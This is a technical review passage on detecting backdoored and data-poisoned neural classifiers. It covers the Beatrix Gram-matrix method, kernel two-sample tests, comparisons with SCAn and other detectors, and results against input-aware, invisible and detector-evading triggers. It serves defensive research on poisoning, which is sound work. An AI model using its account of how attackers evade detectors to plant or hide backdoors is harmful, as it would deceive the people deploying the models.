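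*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) uses Gram matrices to recognise images that belong to none of a network's classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 may label a photograph of a house number "dog", but its inner layers probably won't respond as they do to real dogs. For each class, the method records the lowest and highest value of every Gram entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class. It then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside those ranges. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, it rejected 97.6 percent of house numbers on one network. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance rejected 87.8 percent, even though it was tuned on a sample of the house numbers.

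The method did not work well when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, as CIFAR-100 photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. This is a concern for backdoor detection because a stop sign with a sticker is much closer to the training data than a house number is to a picture of a dog. Ma and colleagues still treat triggered images as unfamiliar, on the grounds that their internal features do not fit the label the network gives them.

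### Higher orders and the choice of layer

Sastry and Oore also introduced higher-order Gram matrices, which give more weight to strong readings. They raise every reading to the power *p*, compute the Gram matrix, and take the *p*-th root of each entry to keep the orders on a similar scale:

$$G^p = \left(v^p (v^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}, \qquad G^p_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}^p\,v_{jk}^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

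Order 1 is the ordinary Gram matrix. At order 2, the off-diagonal entry is √(1 × 1 + 9 × 9) = √82 ≈ 9.06 for the first example image and √(1 × 9 + 9 × 1) = √18 ≈ 4.24 for the second. The first entry is now 2.1 times the second, compared with 1.7 times at order 1. If no reading is negative, the entry approaches the largest product at any single position as the order *p* grows, which is 9 for the first image and 3 for the second. Raising the order therefore shifts the entry from measuring the total joint activity of two channels toward measuring its peak.

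With only one position, the sum has a single term and the root cancels the power:

$$\left(v_i^p\,v_j^p\right)^{1/p} = v_i\,v_j$$

If the features are also non-negative, every order gives the same matrix. This holds for the 512-entry feature vector of the traffic-sign classifier that Tang and colleagues used with SCAn. Using four orders would take about four times as much computation as using one and would produce four identical matrices. Even the order-1 matrix adds no information to the vector, although the product of two features can be unusual when neither feature is.

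To benefit from higher orders, a defender therefore has to choose a layer that still has several positions. Sastry and Oore used every layer and found that the earlier ones were much more informative for their task. Ma and colleagues used a single layer but did not name it. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, includes a reimplementation of their method that lets the user choose the layer, according to its documentation, *detection_pretrain.beatrix*.

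The layer also determines whether readings can be negative. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that an ordinary Gram matrix stays the same if every reading changes sign. When there is only one position, even-order Gram matrices also lose the sign of each product. Neither problem arises if the readings are taken after an operation that replaces negative values with zero.

### What each order can detect

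Ma and colleagues justify Gram matrices by an argument about moments, which are averages of powers and products of features. For a feature vector *x* with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table of average products is

$$E[xx^\top] = \mu\mu^\top + \Sigma$$

A comparison of means uses only $\mu$, while the expected Gram matrix also depends on $\Sigma$. For the genuine and planted speed-limit signs with equal means, the two expected matrices are

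$$\begin{pmatrix} 40 & 33 \\ 33 & 29 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 27 \\ 27 & 29 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are averages over many feature vectors, but Beatrix scores one image at a time. If the features are normally distributed, the product of digits and board has a standard deviation of about 21 among genuine signs, so a difference of 6 between the averages is almost no help in judging a single sign.

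Li and colleagues interpret each position in a layer as a sample, so the argument becomes useful for a single image when the layer has many positions. With 16 independent positions, the average product within one image would have a standard deviation of 5.3. With 196, it would be 1.5, and a difference of 6 would be easy to see. Neighbouring positions in a real image are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

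*Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (2017) also shows that channels with quite different means and variances can have the same Gram matrix, because a change in the mean can offset a change in the covariance. For example, a channel with activations (0, 1) and one with activations (0.71, 0.71) both have a diagonal entry of about 1. Comparing their means would separate them, so an order-1 Gram matrix is not strictly better than an average.

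Higher orders resolve some of these cases. An order-1 entry depends on products of two readings, an order-2 entry on products of four and an order-4 entry on products of eight. The table compares pairs of images that differ in one respect.

| Difference between the two images | Channel averages | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two channels peak at the same position, or at different ones | 2 and 2 | 10 and 6 | 9.06 and 4.24 |
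| One channel reads (0, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.71 |
| One channel reads (0, 3, 3), or (1, 1, 4) | 2 and 2 | 18 and 18 | 12.7 and 16.1 |
| Three channels are never all active at one position, or are once | equal | equal | equal |

In the third row, the two images have the same average and the same order-1 entry, but one has a stronger peak. A small trigger that strongly activates a channel in one place could cause this.

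The last row is possible because each entry in a Gram matrix involves at most two channels. Suppose three channels are each either inactive (0) or active (1) at four positions. In the first image, a different pair of channels is active at each of three positions, and no channel is active at the fourth. In the second image, all three channels are active at one position, and each is active alone at one of the other three. In both images, every channel is active at two positions and every pair is active together at one. Raising 0 or 1 to a power does not change it, so the two images have identical Gram matrices at every order.

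In Beatrix, higher orders add new moments only for layers with several positions. If a layer gives a single non-negative vector *x* per image, taking the *p*-th root undoes the *p*-th power before any averaging over images, so every order gives the same result. Ma and colleagues conclude that each order adds new moments, but in their published argument they treat an image's features as a single vector and leave out the root.

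### Scoring one image

To score an image, the defender first needs some clean images of each class, 30 in most of the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each clean image, compute the Gram matrices of orders 1 to *P*. They are symmetric, so keep only the entries on and above the diagonal, and join these into one long list.
2. For each class and each entry in the list, find the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
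3. Set a normal range for each entry, from min = median − 10 MAD to max = median + 10 MAD.
4. Compute the same list for the new image and compare it with the ranges of the class that the network assigned. An entry *s* inside its range counts as 0. An entry above it counts as (*s* − max)/max, and an entry below it as (min − *s*)/min.
5. Average these values over all entries. The result is the image's deviation.

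Suppose one entry has the values 90, 94, 96, 98, 100, 101, 103, 107 and 112 in nine clean images of speed-limit signs. The median is 100 and the MAD is 4, so the normal range is 60 to 140. A new image with a value of 130 contributes nothing, although 130 is higher than all nine clean values. A value of 200 contributes 60/140, or 0.43.

The range is very wide. For a normal distribution, 10 MAD is about 6.7 standard deviations, so an entry would fall outside its range by chance about once in 65 billion times. The distributions of real entries have longer tails, and a MAD from 30 images is only an estimate, so clean images can have some deviation too.

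If readings can't be negative, many entries can leave the range only by exceeding the upper limit. Each entry is a sum of non-negative products, so it can't fall below zero, and the lower limit is negative whenever the MAD is more than a tenth of the median. In the two-channel example, suppose the off-diagonal entry is around 10 for clean images and 6 for triggered images. This entry would contribute to the score only if the MAD of the clean images were below 0.4. Beatrix is therefore better at detecting unusually high joint activity between channels than unusually low joint activity.

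The printed formula also needs two repairs. If two channels have no joint activity in more than half of the clean images, the median and MAD for that pair are both zero, and any joint activity in a new image causes division by zero. Such an entry could be strong evidence of a trigger, so an implementation should add a small constant to the denominator instead of dropping the entry. If readings can be negative, the limit can be negative too, and dividing by it can make an excursion lower the score. Sastry and Oore avoid this by dividing by the absolute value of the limit.

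### Why the range uses medians

Sastry and Oore could use the lowest and highest values as their range because they had the whole training set. With only 30 clean images, a new clean image has a 2 in 31 chance of falling outside the range on any given entry, since each of the 31 images is equally likely to have the lowest or highest value. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order, so a clean image would have about 8,500 entries outside the range on average. With 5,000 clean images, it would have about 53.

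A single poisoned image among the clean ones can also distort a range based on extremes. If a poisoned image with a value of 200 joined the nine clean signs in the example, the range would extend to 200, and later poisoned images with that value would contribute nothing. The median would rise only to 100.5 and the MAD to 5.5, so the upper limit would rise from 140 to 155.5, and a value of 200 would still contribute 0.29. Ma and colleagues compared the two detectors with poisoned images among the clean ones and found Beatrix much more robust.

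The Beatrix paper also tests a version of the method with the mean and variance in place of the median and MAD. When this version screened single CIFAR-10 images for sample-specific triggers, its precision was 79.0 percent, compared with 95.4 percent for the original. On GTSRB the difference was smaller, with an F1 of 96.6 percent compared with 99.8 percent. The comparison may not isolate the benefit of medians, because the two versions' ranges differ in width. Ten standard deviations are about 1.5 times as wide as 10 MAD for normal data, and the paper's formula for the variant uses the variance, which is in squared units.

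### Why each entry has its own range

Beatrix computes a separate range for each Gram entry, which needs only a median and a MAD, instead of using Mahalanobis distance, which would account for the covariance between entries. With 512 channels and four orders, each image has 525,312 entries. Their covariance matrix would have about 138 billion distinct values, and the defender has 30 images per class from which to estimate them. Ma and colleagues add that the Gram matrix already accounts for correlations between features.

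Gram matrices capture correlations between channels, but their entries are themselves correlated. Each of the 512 channels appears in 512 entries per order, so one unusually strong channel can push hundreds of entries out of range, and the score counts each one. A brighter photograph might raise nearly all the entries. An unusual combination of entries adds nothing to the score if each entry is within its own range. Resampling clean images shows the defender how high their scores get, but it can't recover information about combinations that the score leaves out.

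When Sastry and Oore summed each row of the Gram matrix and checked only the 512 sums instead of the 131,328 entries, their results changed by less than half a percentage point. A row sum measures how strongly one channel is active together with all the others, so their detector apparently needed little information about particular pairs of channels. But their task was to recognise unfamiliar images, and triggers that change only a few pairs could be harder to detect from row sums.

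### Setting the threshold

The defender still has to decide how large a deviation is suspicious. Ma and colleagues set the threshold by resampling the clean images. They hold out a random fraction 1/*T* of the images, compute the medians and MADs from the rest, and score the held-out images. They repeat this *T* times and use a chosen percentile of the resulting deviations as the threshold. At the 95th percentile, the detector will wrongly flag about one clean input in 20.

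They call this bootstrapping, but it is closer to cross-validation, because the images being scored do not contribute to the ranges. With so few images, scores would be too low if each image helped set the ranges it was scored against. The threshold needs no triggered examples, but its accuracy depends on the number of clean ones. Thirty images yield 30 deviations, so a 95th percentile for a single class depends mainly on the two highest. Combining the deviations from all 43 GTSRB classes would give 1,290, making the threshold more stable if clean images have similar deviations in every class.

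### How many orders to use

Ma and colleagues varied *P*, the highest order included, from 1 to 9. The false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate stopped improving noticeably once *P* reached 4. They used four orders in most of their later experiments, and they say in their conference slides that three or four are enough. This fits the fact that, at order 4, a position where the product of two channels is twice as large as at another position contributes 16 times as much to the sum. The entry therefore already depends mostly on the strongest positions, and raising the order further changes little.

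The time per image rose by about 8.7 microseconds per order, from 8.9 microseconds with one order to 35.1 with four and 78.5 with nine. Using nine orders instead of four would add only about 43 seconds to the screening of a million images. In the same paper, STRIP took 0.04 seconds for a single image, about 500 times as long as Beatrix with nine orders. Memory may be a better reason to stop at four. With 512 channels and the 43 classes of GTSRB, the defender must store another 11.3 million range limits for each additional order.

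Ma and colleagues contrast their four orders with the ten used by Sastry and Oore, and conclude that recognising unfamiliar images requires much higher orders than detecting triggers. The evidence for this is weak. When Sastry and Oore tested each order separately, detection improved with the order and then levelled off, with some variation above order 4. They stopped at 10 because larger powers would have required extra computation to prevent numerical overflow, so their choice does not show that recognising unfamiliar images requires all ten.

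## Naming the poisoned class with a kernel test, and results on sample-specific triggers

A threshold on Beatrix's scores divides the images that a network assigns to a class into two groups. Even a clean class has some images above the threshold, so the defender still has to decide whether they are poisoned or just unusual. Ma and colleagues measure how much the two groups differ and look for classes where the difference is abnormally large. Their measure is based on maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no model of how the features are distributed.

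### Similarity within and between groups

A kernel is a function that gives a similarity score to two feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\beta\lVert x-y\rVert^2\right)$$

Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between vectors grows, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, vectors 1 unit apart score 0.90, vectors 3 units apart score 0.41 and vectors 6 units apart score 0.03.

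For two groups *P* and *Q*, let $a_P$ be the average similarity of two members of *P*, $a_Q$ the same for *Q*, and *b* the average similarity of a member of *P* and a member of *Q*. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = a_P + a_Q - 2b$$

If both groups come from the same distribution, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, and the result is 0. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual estimate for groups of different sizes, which leaves out each vector's similarity to itself. It also gives the definition that explains the name, in which the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function in a family determined by the kernel.

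The genuine and planted speed-limit signs from the last section had the same means and variances, but covariances of 3 and −3. SCAn relies on the distance between their means, which is 0. If the features are normally distributed and $\beta = 0.1$, two genuine signs have an average similarity of 0.434, and so do two planted signs. A genuine sign and a planted one have an average similarity of 0.385. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.434 + 0.434 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.098, so the kernel can distinguish the two groups even though their means are the same.

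A simpler kernel, the dot product of the two vectors, would give 0 here because it measures only the distance between the means. The Gaussian kernel also responds to other differences, as its Taylor series shows. For a single feature,

$$e^{-\beta(x-y)^2} = e^{-\beta x^2}e^{-\beta y^2}\left(1 + 2\beta xy + \frac{(2\beta xy)^2}{2!} + \frac{(2\beta xy)^3}{3!} + \dots\right)$$

Substituting this into the definition gives a sum of squared differences, one for each power of the feature:

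$$\text{MMD}^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(2\beta)^k}{k!}\left(E_P\big[x^k e^{-\beta x^2}\big] - E_Q\big[x^k e^{-\beta x^2}\big]\right)^2$$

The term with $k=1$ resembles a comparison of means, the term with $k=2$ a comparison of average squares, and so on. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) uses the same expansion to explain why the Gaussian kernel covers statistics of every order. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) calls a kernel "characteristic" if two different distributions never share the same average representation, so their discrepancy is never zero. It also describes the estimate as consistent, meaning that it approaches the true discrepancy as the samples grow.

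With few images, a difference confined to high moments can be smaller than the sampling noise, because the factor $(2\beta)^k/k!$ shrinks quickly. Almost every pair scores 0 if $\beta$ is too large and 1 if it is too small. Ma and colleagues do not say what value they used.

### The regularised version

Beatrix uses a variant from Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. It subtracts a share $\kappa$ of the similarity within each group:

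$$\text{RMMD} = (1-\kappa)(a_P + a_Q) - 2b$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is the ordinary squared discrepancy. Danafar and colleagues recommend $\kappa = 1$, which minimises the variance of the estimate, and report that it increases the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. They compared two 25-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean but variances of 1.5 and 1.8. The regularised test had a power of 1.00 and the ordinary one 0.88. In a harder comparison, between a uniform distribution and one with a slight ripple, the regularised test had a power of 0.40 and the ordinary one 0.23, with 200 samples from each distribution. They used $\kappa = 0.8$ here, which worked better than 1 at that sample size.

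Ma and colleagues chose this version because it is supposed to work better when the groups are small and unequal. Simulations by Danafar and colleagues support the claim about small groups, but they used equal numbers from each distribution. A benefit for unequal groups is still plausible. If Beatrix flags 50 images and accepts 950, the estimate of *b* uses 47,500 pairs, but the average similarity within the flagged group uses only 1,225 and is therefore noisier. Setting $\kappa = 1$ removes that average.

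The drawback is that only $-2b$ remains, and this term depends on how varied the class is, even when the class is clean. The table shows the two statistics for the signs in the example and for a clean class with twice the variance, again with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Class and split | MMD² | RMMD with κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speed-limit signs, split at random | 0 | −0.87 |
| Genuine signs against planted signs | 0.10 | −0.77 |
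| Clean class with twice the variance, split at random | 0 | −0.58 |

The ordinary discrepancy is higher for the poisoned class than for either clean class. The regularised statistic is highest for the varied clean class, so a defender looking for high values would suspect the wrong class. This problem would be smaller with $\kappa$ closer to 0, but Ma and colleagues do not give the value they used.

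*Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2022) regularises the test differently, using covariance information as well as averages. It also shows that a test based on the ordinary discrepancy is not optimal, because another test can detect smaller differences with the same number of samples.

### From two groups to a ranking of classes

To find poisoned classes, Beatrix collects many inputs and proceeds as follows:

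1. Group the inputs by the class that the network assigned.
2. Score each input against that class's clean images, and split the inputs at the threshold.
3. Compute the regularised discrepancy between the two groups.
4. Compute an anomaly index for each class as SCAn does, with the discrepancy in place of *J*, and flag classes with an index of at least $e^2$.

Ma and colleagues also adopt SCAn's claim that this threshold gives a confidence above $1 - 10^{-9}$. They justify this with a theorem that the regularised statistic is approximately normal in large samples. But the theorem applies to repeated samples from the same two distributions, while the index compares different classes. The theorem also assumes independent draws, whereas Beatrix selects the flagged images because they are unusual, so the two groups differ even in a clean class.

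Comparing the classes corrects for this if the effect is about equal in every clean class. So Beatrix avoids SCAn's assumption that features are normally distributed, but it still assumes that clean classes get similar scores.

The discrepancy improves on SCAn in that it depends on averages, so it doesn't grow with the size of the class. The number of poisoned images still affects it, because the flagged group also contains some genuine ones. Suppose a class has 1,000 genuine images, and the threshold wrongly flags 50 of them along with every poisoned image. Poisoned images then make up 80 percent of the flagged group if there are 200 of them, but 29 percent if there are 20. If the wrongly flagged images are otherwise typical of the class, the ordinary squared discrepancy is proportional to the square of that share. It falls to 64 percent of its value for a fully poisoned group when there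 are 200 poisoned images, and to 8 percent when there are 20.

BackdoorBench's documentation of its Beatrix implementation lists only the scoring of individual examples against a threshold, so results from that implementation do not test the kernel ranking of classes.

### Results on input-aware triggers

Most of the evidence for Beatrix comes from tests on the attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020). The attack trains the classifier together with a network that generates the triggers. Some training images carry triggers made for other images but keep their correct labels. Like cover images, these train the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

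Ma and colleagues reproduced the attack with success rates of 99.7 percent on GTSRB and 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10. The networks still correctly classified 96.1 percent of GTSRB images and 88.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images when the trigger had been made for a different image. The comparison used one network for each possible target class, 43 on GTSRB and 10 on CIFAR-10. For universal triggers, it used four fixed patterns and four times as many networks. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

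| Detector | GTSRB, input-aware | GTSRB, universal | CIFAR-10, input-aware | CIFAR-10, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flagging classes* | | | | |
| Beatrix | 91.1 | 96.8 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| SCAn | 36.9 | 96.2 | 47.1 | 91.4 |
| Activation clustering | 11.1 | 92.5 | 42.1 | 79.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.4 | 75.4 | 30.8 | 66.7 |
| *Flagging networks* | | | | |
| MNTD | 69.4 | 85.8 | 60.4 | 77.3 |
| ABS | 32.7 | 87.7 | 42.3 | 63.2 |
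| *Flagging single inputs* | | | | |
| Beatrix | 99.8 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| SCAn | 75.3 | 91.4 | 33.0 | 93.5 |
| STRIP | 29.7 | 91.9 | 28.3 | 91.7 |
| SentiNet | 0 | 93.8 | 0 | 93.5 |

SCAn and Beatrix were almost equally good at finding the target classes of universal triggers. On GTSRB, Beatrix found 168 of 172 with 7 false alarms, and SCAn found 165 with 6. On input-aware triggers, Beatrix found 41 of 43 targets with 6 false alarms, while SCAn found 19 with 41 false alarms. Ma and colleagues used their own reimplementation of SCAn, but a programming error is unlikely to explain this failure because the same code worked well on universal triggers.

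The CIFAR-10 result for input-aware triggers depends on only ten networks. Beatrix found all ten targets with two false alarms, while SCAn found four with three false alarms. If the two detectors were equally likely to find a target that the other missed, the chance that Beatrix would find all six targets on which they disagreed is 1 in 64. Beatrix's advantage is probably real, but its F1 of 90.9 percent is imprecise, since missing one target would have reduced it to 85.7 percent.

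The paper's abstract contrasts Beatrix's F1 score of 91.1 percent on GTSRB with 36.9 percent for the state of the art, but leaves out MNTD, which scored 69.4 percent in the same comparison. MNTD trains thousands of clean and backdoored networks, then trains a classifier to distinguish them by their outputs. It can't name the poisoned class, so its score is not directly comparable. Half of the networks in its test were backdoored, so flagging every network would have given an F1 of 66.7 percent, while flagging every GTSRB class would have given only 4.5 percent. MNTD was still much better at telling the networks apart than flagging every network would be. It recognised about 56 percent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the clean ones.

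The tests on single inputs used 4,000 images from each dataset, half of them triggered. Beatrix wrongly flagged about 4.8 percent of clean inputs on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 percent on GTSRB. As with SCAn, false alarms would outnumber correct ones if attacks were rare. With 100 triggered inputs among 100,000, Beatrix would raise about 4,800 false alarms on CIFAR-10 and 200 on GTSRB.

Beatrix is also much faster than SCAn, which has to split a class again for every new input. SCAn took 13.58 seconds per image on GTSRB, and Beatrix took 35 microseconds once the defender had prepared the ranges.

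Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack involves more than data poisoning, because they assume that the attacker fully controls training and gives the victim the finished network. They therefore leave out defences that inspect training data. Ma and colleagues state that their attacker can poison the training data but has no direct access to the model. So the results on input-aware triggers are evidence about screening inputs to a model from an untrusted supplier, and only indirect evidence about finding poisoned examples in a training set.

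### Replacing the kernel test

To test how much the kernel contributes, Ma and colleagues replaced the regularised discrepancy with a Mahalanobis distance, which compares only the means of the two groups. The table also includes the version from the last section, which keeps the kernel and scores images with means and variances. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for input-aware triggers.

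| Version | GTSRB: targets found, of 43 | GTSRB: false alarms | GTSRB: F1 | CIFAR-10: targets found, of 10 | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 41 | 6 | 91.1% | 10 | 2 | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance instead of kernel | 33 | 12 | 75.0% | 1 | 2 | 15.4% |
| Mean and variance instead of medians | 42 | 12 | 86.6% | 5 | 1 | 62.5% |

The kernel test made a large difference on CIFAR-10 and a moderate one on GTSRB. Higher moments may not have caused all of the improvement, because Mahalanobis distance also requires a covariance matrix. With 30 clean images per class, a defender has 1,290 images on GTSRB but only 300 on CIFAR-10, too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 512 features. This could explain why the Mahalanobis version did so much worse on CIFAR-10, but Ma and colleagues do not say how they estimated the matrix. A dot-product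 kernel would be a better control, because it would compare the means without a covariance matrix.

Using medians to score images helped more on CIFAR-10, where the mean-and-variance version missed half the targets, than on GTSRB. On GTSRB, the mean-and-variance version found one more target than Beatrix but produced twice as many false alarms.

### Why SCAn did worse

SCAn models two groups with different means and the same covariance. This suits a universal trigger, because every poisoned image contains the same pattern, which is likely to shift the images' features in a similar direction. When each image has its own trigger, the features can shift in many directions, and these shifts partly cancel in the poisoned group's mean.

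Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a class are poisoned and each is shifted by 3 standard deviations. The correct split has a *J* of 810 if all the shifts are in one direction, as in the earlier example, but a *J* of 0 if they are spread evenly over 512 directions and cancel, because the poisoned and clean images then have the same mean. Looking for another split hardly helps either, since the variance in any one direction rises by only about 0.2 percent. Beatrix compares each image with clean images of its class, so it can flag poisoned images that have little in common with one another.

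Ma and colleagues also blame SCAn's assumptions but offer limited direct evidence. They projected the feature vectors of one CIFAR-10 target class onto two principal components and found that clean and poisoned images separated under a universal trigger but mixed under an input-aware one. They did not report the distance between the two groups' means or compare their covariance matrices, which would test the explanation more directly.

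The explanation seems incomplete for GTSRB, because the Mahalanobis version of Beatrix also compares means, yet its F1 was 75.0 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for SCAn. One important difference is that the Mahalanobis version gets its two groups from the Gram scores, while SCAn searches for a split. With better groups, the means apparently differed enough to identify most of the targets, so SCAn may have lost more accuracy on GTSRB by finding the wrong groups than by comparing only their means. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis version did worse than SCAn, so better groups were not enough there.

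### Invisible triggers in poisoned training data

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li et al., 2020) describes an attack that fits the data-poisoning setting, in which the attacker changes some training images and labels but has no control over how the victim trains the network. An encoder network hides a short string in each image as faint noise that differs from image to image.

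Li and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of their training images. Their ImageNet subset has 200 classes of 500 images each, so the target class received about 10,000 poisoned images, roughly 95 percent of its total. Beatrix flagged only the target class in the infected network they released. The result is encouraging, but a class that consists almost entirely of poisoned images is an extreme case.

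For a wider comparison, Ma and colleagues made 20 infected ImageNet networks, each with a different target class.

| Detector | Targets found, of 20 | False alarms | F1 for classes | F1 for single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | 17 | 0 | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| SCAn | 8 | 3 | 51.6% | 58.0% |
| Activation clustering | 18 | 33 | 50.7% | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 7 | 37 | 21.9% | – |

Beatrix had the best F1, mainly because it produced no false alarms. Activation clustering found one more target, and its 33 false alarms averaged fewer than two per network. A defender who could inspect two or three suspicious classes by hand might prefer activation clustering to SCAn, although their F1 scores were almost the same. Ma and colleagues did not include MNTD in this comparison.

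### No test on source-specific triggers

Ma and colleagues discuss source-specific triggers at length but never test Beatrix against them. Their appendices cover composite, warping and multiple triggers, and the last one tests clean images with more colour variation. The case for SCAn rests mainly on source-specific triggers, so the missing test is a serious gap in the comparison. Beatrix may detect them too, but its results on universal and sample-specific triggers do not show this.

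The composite attack comes closest to a source-specific trigger because its label also depends on a combination of features. It trains a network to label a mixture of an airplane and an automobile as a bird, using ordinary features of the two classes instead of an added pattern. Beatrix flagged only the bird class and caught 92.1 percent of the mixed images at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. But a mixed image contains parts of two objects, which may make its features more unusual than those of a stop sign with a small sticker.

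### How many clean images Beatrix needs

Beatrix could still identify the poisoned class with eight clean images per class instead of 30. This result is about ranking classes, but eight images are too few to estimate a threshold that reliably flags only 5 percent of a class's clean inputs.

Beatrix also worked when up to five of the 30 images in each class (about 16 percent) were poisoned. SCAn's limit was similar, at 17 percent, but the two tests used different kinds of trigger and different amounts of reference data, so the detectors may not be equally tolerant.

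In the last appendix, Ma and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the clean images. The poisoned class still stood out when they altered all 30 images. They present this as a test on data that are not normally distributed. It also tests whether the reference images have to match the lighting and colour of later inputs, though it covers only one kind of mismatch.

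### Other triggers, text and speech

The table gives the share of triggered inputs that Beatrix caught in several further tests when it wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean inputs.

| Trigger | Data | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections added to the image | Traffic signs | 99.99% |
| Airplane mixed with automobile | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% |
| Characters replaced with look-alikes | Toxic comments | 89.8% |
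| Noise lasting 0.05 seconds | Spoken words | 77.5% |
| Generated sentence added at the end | Toxic comments | 75.2% |

The results were weaker for text and speech. For text, a language model wrote the trigger sentences to suit each comment, and this variation may have made them harder to detect. But the speech trigger was a short burst of noise, and Beatrix still missed more than a fifth of the recordings that contained it. This suggests that Gram statistics may be less informative in some networks. The speech model was a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step and lacks the grid of channels and positions that Gram matrices were developed for.

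Beatrix identified the target class among the ten spoken words. The comments had only two classes, toxic and non-toxic, which is too few for an anomaly index, so Ma and colleagues evaluated only how well Beatrix screened single inputs.

Another test used BadEncoder, an attack on pretrained image encoders that other people use to build classifiers. Beatrix caught 99.8 percent of triggered images on one encoder and 100 percent on another, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It used the encoders' feature vectors, which have one value per feature. The last section showed that higher orders add no information to the first-order products in this case. These results therefore do not support the use of higher orders, which Ma and colleagues present as an important part of the method.

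### When every class is a target

When Ma and colleagues used input-aware triggers to make every class a target, the regularised discrepancies were high for most classes. No class stood out, so the anomaly index failed.

They argue that Beatrix is still effective because most of these discrepancies were much larger than those of clean classes in networks with a single target. To use this comparison, a defender needs to know what values to expect from clean classes in a comparable network. The paper gives no general threshold, and the values depend on $\beta$, $\kappa$ and how varied the classes are. A defender could train a comparison network on trusted data, but someone with enough trusted data for that might not need the suspect model. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with eight triggers, each with a different target. The index may fail in this case because more than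 half of the ten classes are poisoned, but individual triggered inputs still had larger deviations than clean ones.

### An attacker who knows about Beatrix

Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and tries to evade Beatrix. On CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Beatrix caught 87.2 percent of triggered inputs under the weakest version of the attack and 14.0 percent under the strongest version that still produced a usable backdoor. The network's accuracy on clean images fell from 92.7 to 69.5 percent, which a user would probably notice.

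An intermediate version was more worrying because Beatrix caught only 51.7 percent of triggered inputs while accuracy was still 89.8 percent, about 4 points below an ordinary infected network. The attack was less successful on GTSRB, where Beatrix still caught 81.0 percent of triggered inputs after accuracy had fallen to 79.7 percent. These tests only screened single inputs, so they do not show how well the kernel test would identify the target class.

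## Later comparisons, new kinds of data and successor detectors

Ma and colleagues did not test Beatrix on source-specific triggers, and SCAn's results on them came from its designers. Yang and colleagues later ran both detectors on the same poisoned training sets, along with six other detectors and their own, SCR. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of 500 training images) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of 500). The poison was usually 1 or 5 percent of the training set. Detectors that need trusted images had 30 per class, and each result is an average over ten runs.

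The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that four of the detectors detected on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in that order. "Missed" means that SCAn did not identify the poisoned class, and counts as zero in the averages.

| Attack | SCAn | Beatrix | SAM-Beatrix | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (universal) | missed / 95.6 / 99.8 | 62.4 / 26.5 / 99.9 | 96.6 / 43.8 / 99.8 | 98.2 / 99.4 / 100 |
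| Hidden string (sample-specific) | 95.9 / 99.6 / 97.1 | 87.9 / 6.3 / 87.9 | 99.5 / 71.2 / 84.7 | 100 / 100 / 99.9 |
| TaCT (source-specific) | missed / missed / missed | 46.5 / 3.2 / 35.0 | 91.0 / 17.6 / 79.0 | 99.8 / 100 / 100 |
| Adap-Blend | missed / missed / missed | 40.8 / 13.6 / 7.0 | 64.0 / 78.6 / 29.3 | 98.6 / 99.8 / 98.7 |
| Average over all attacks | 40.0 / 65.9 / 65.7 | 81.2 / 37.4 / 53.7 | 83.2 / 68.8 / 77.8 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 99.8 |

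Adap-Blend comes from Qi, Xie and colleagues. They found in 2022 that poisoning can leave little separation between clean and poisoned images in feature space, and that this made SCAn less effective too.

Surprisingly, SCAn missed TaCT, the attack it was built to detect, when Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. They used the same shares of poisoned and cover images as Tang and colleagues, who had reported no false positives there. The two results may still be compatible. Tang and colleagues measured how well SCAn ranks classes, and gave it 1,000 reference images. Yang and colleagues had it decide whether each class was poisoned, and gave it 300 images, fewer than the 512 features in the last layer of their network, ResNet-18. With so few images and only ten classes, a poisoned class can easily have the highest score but stay below the threshold.

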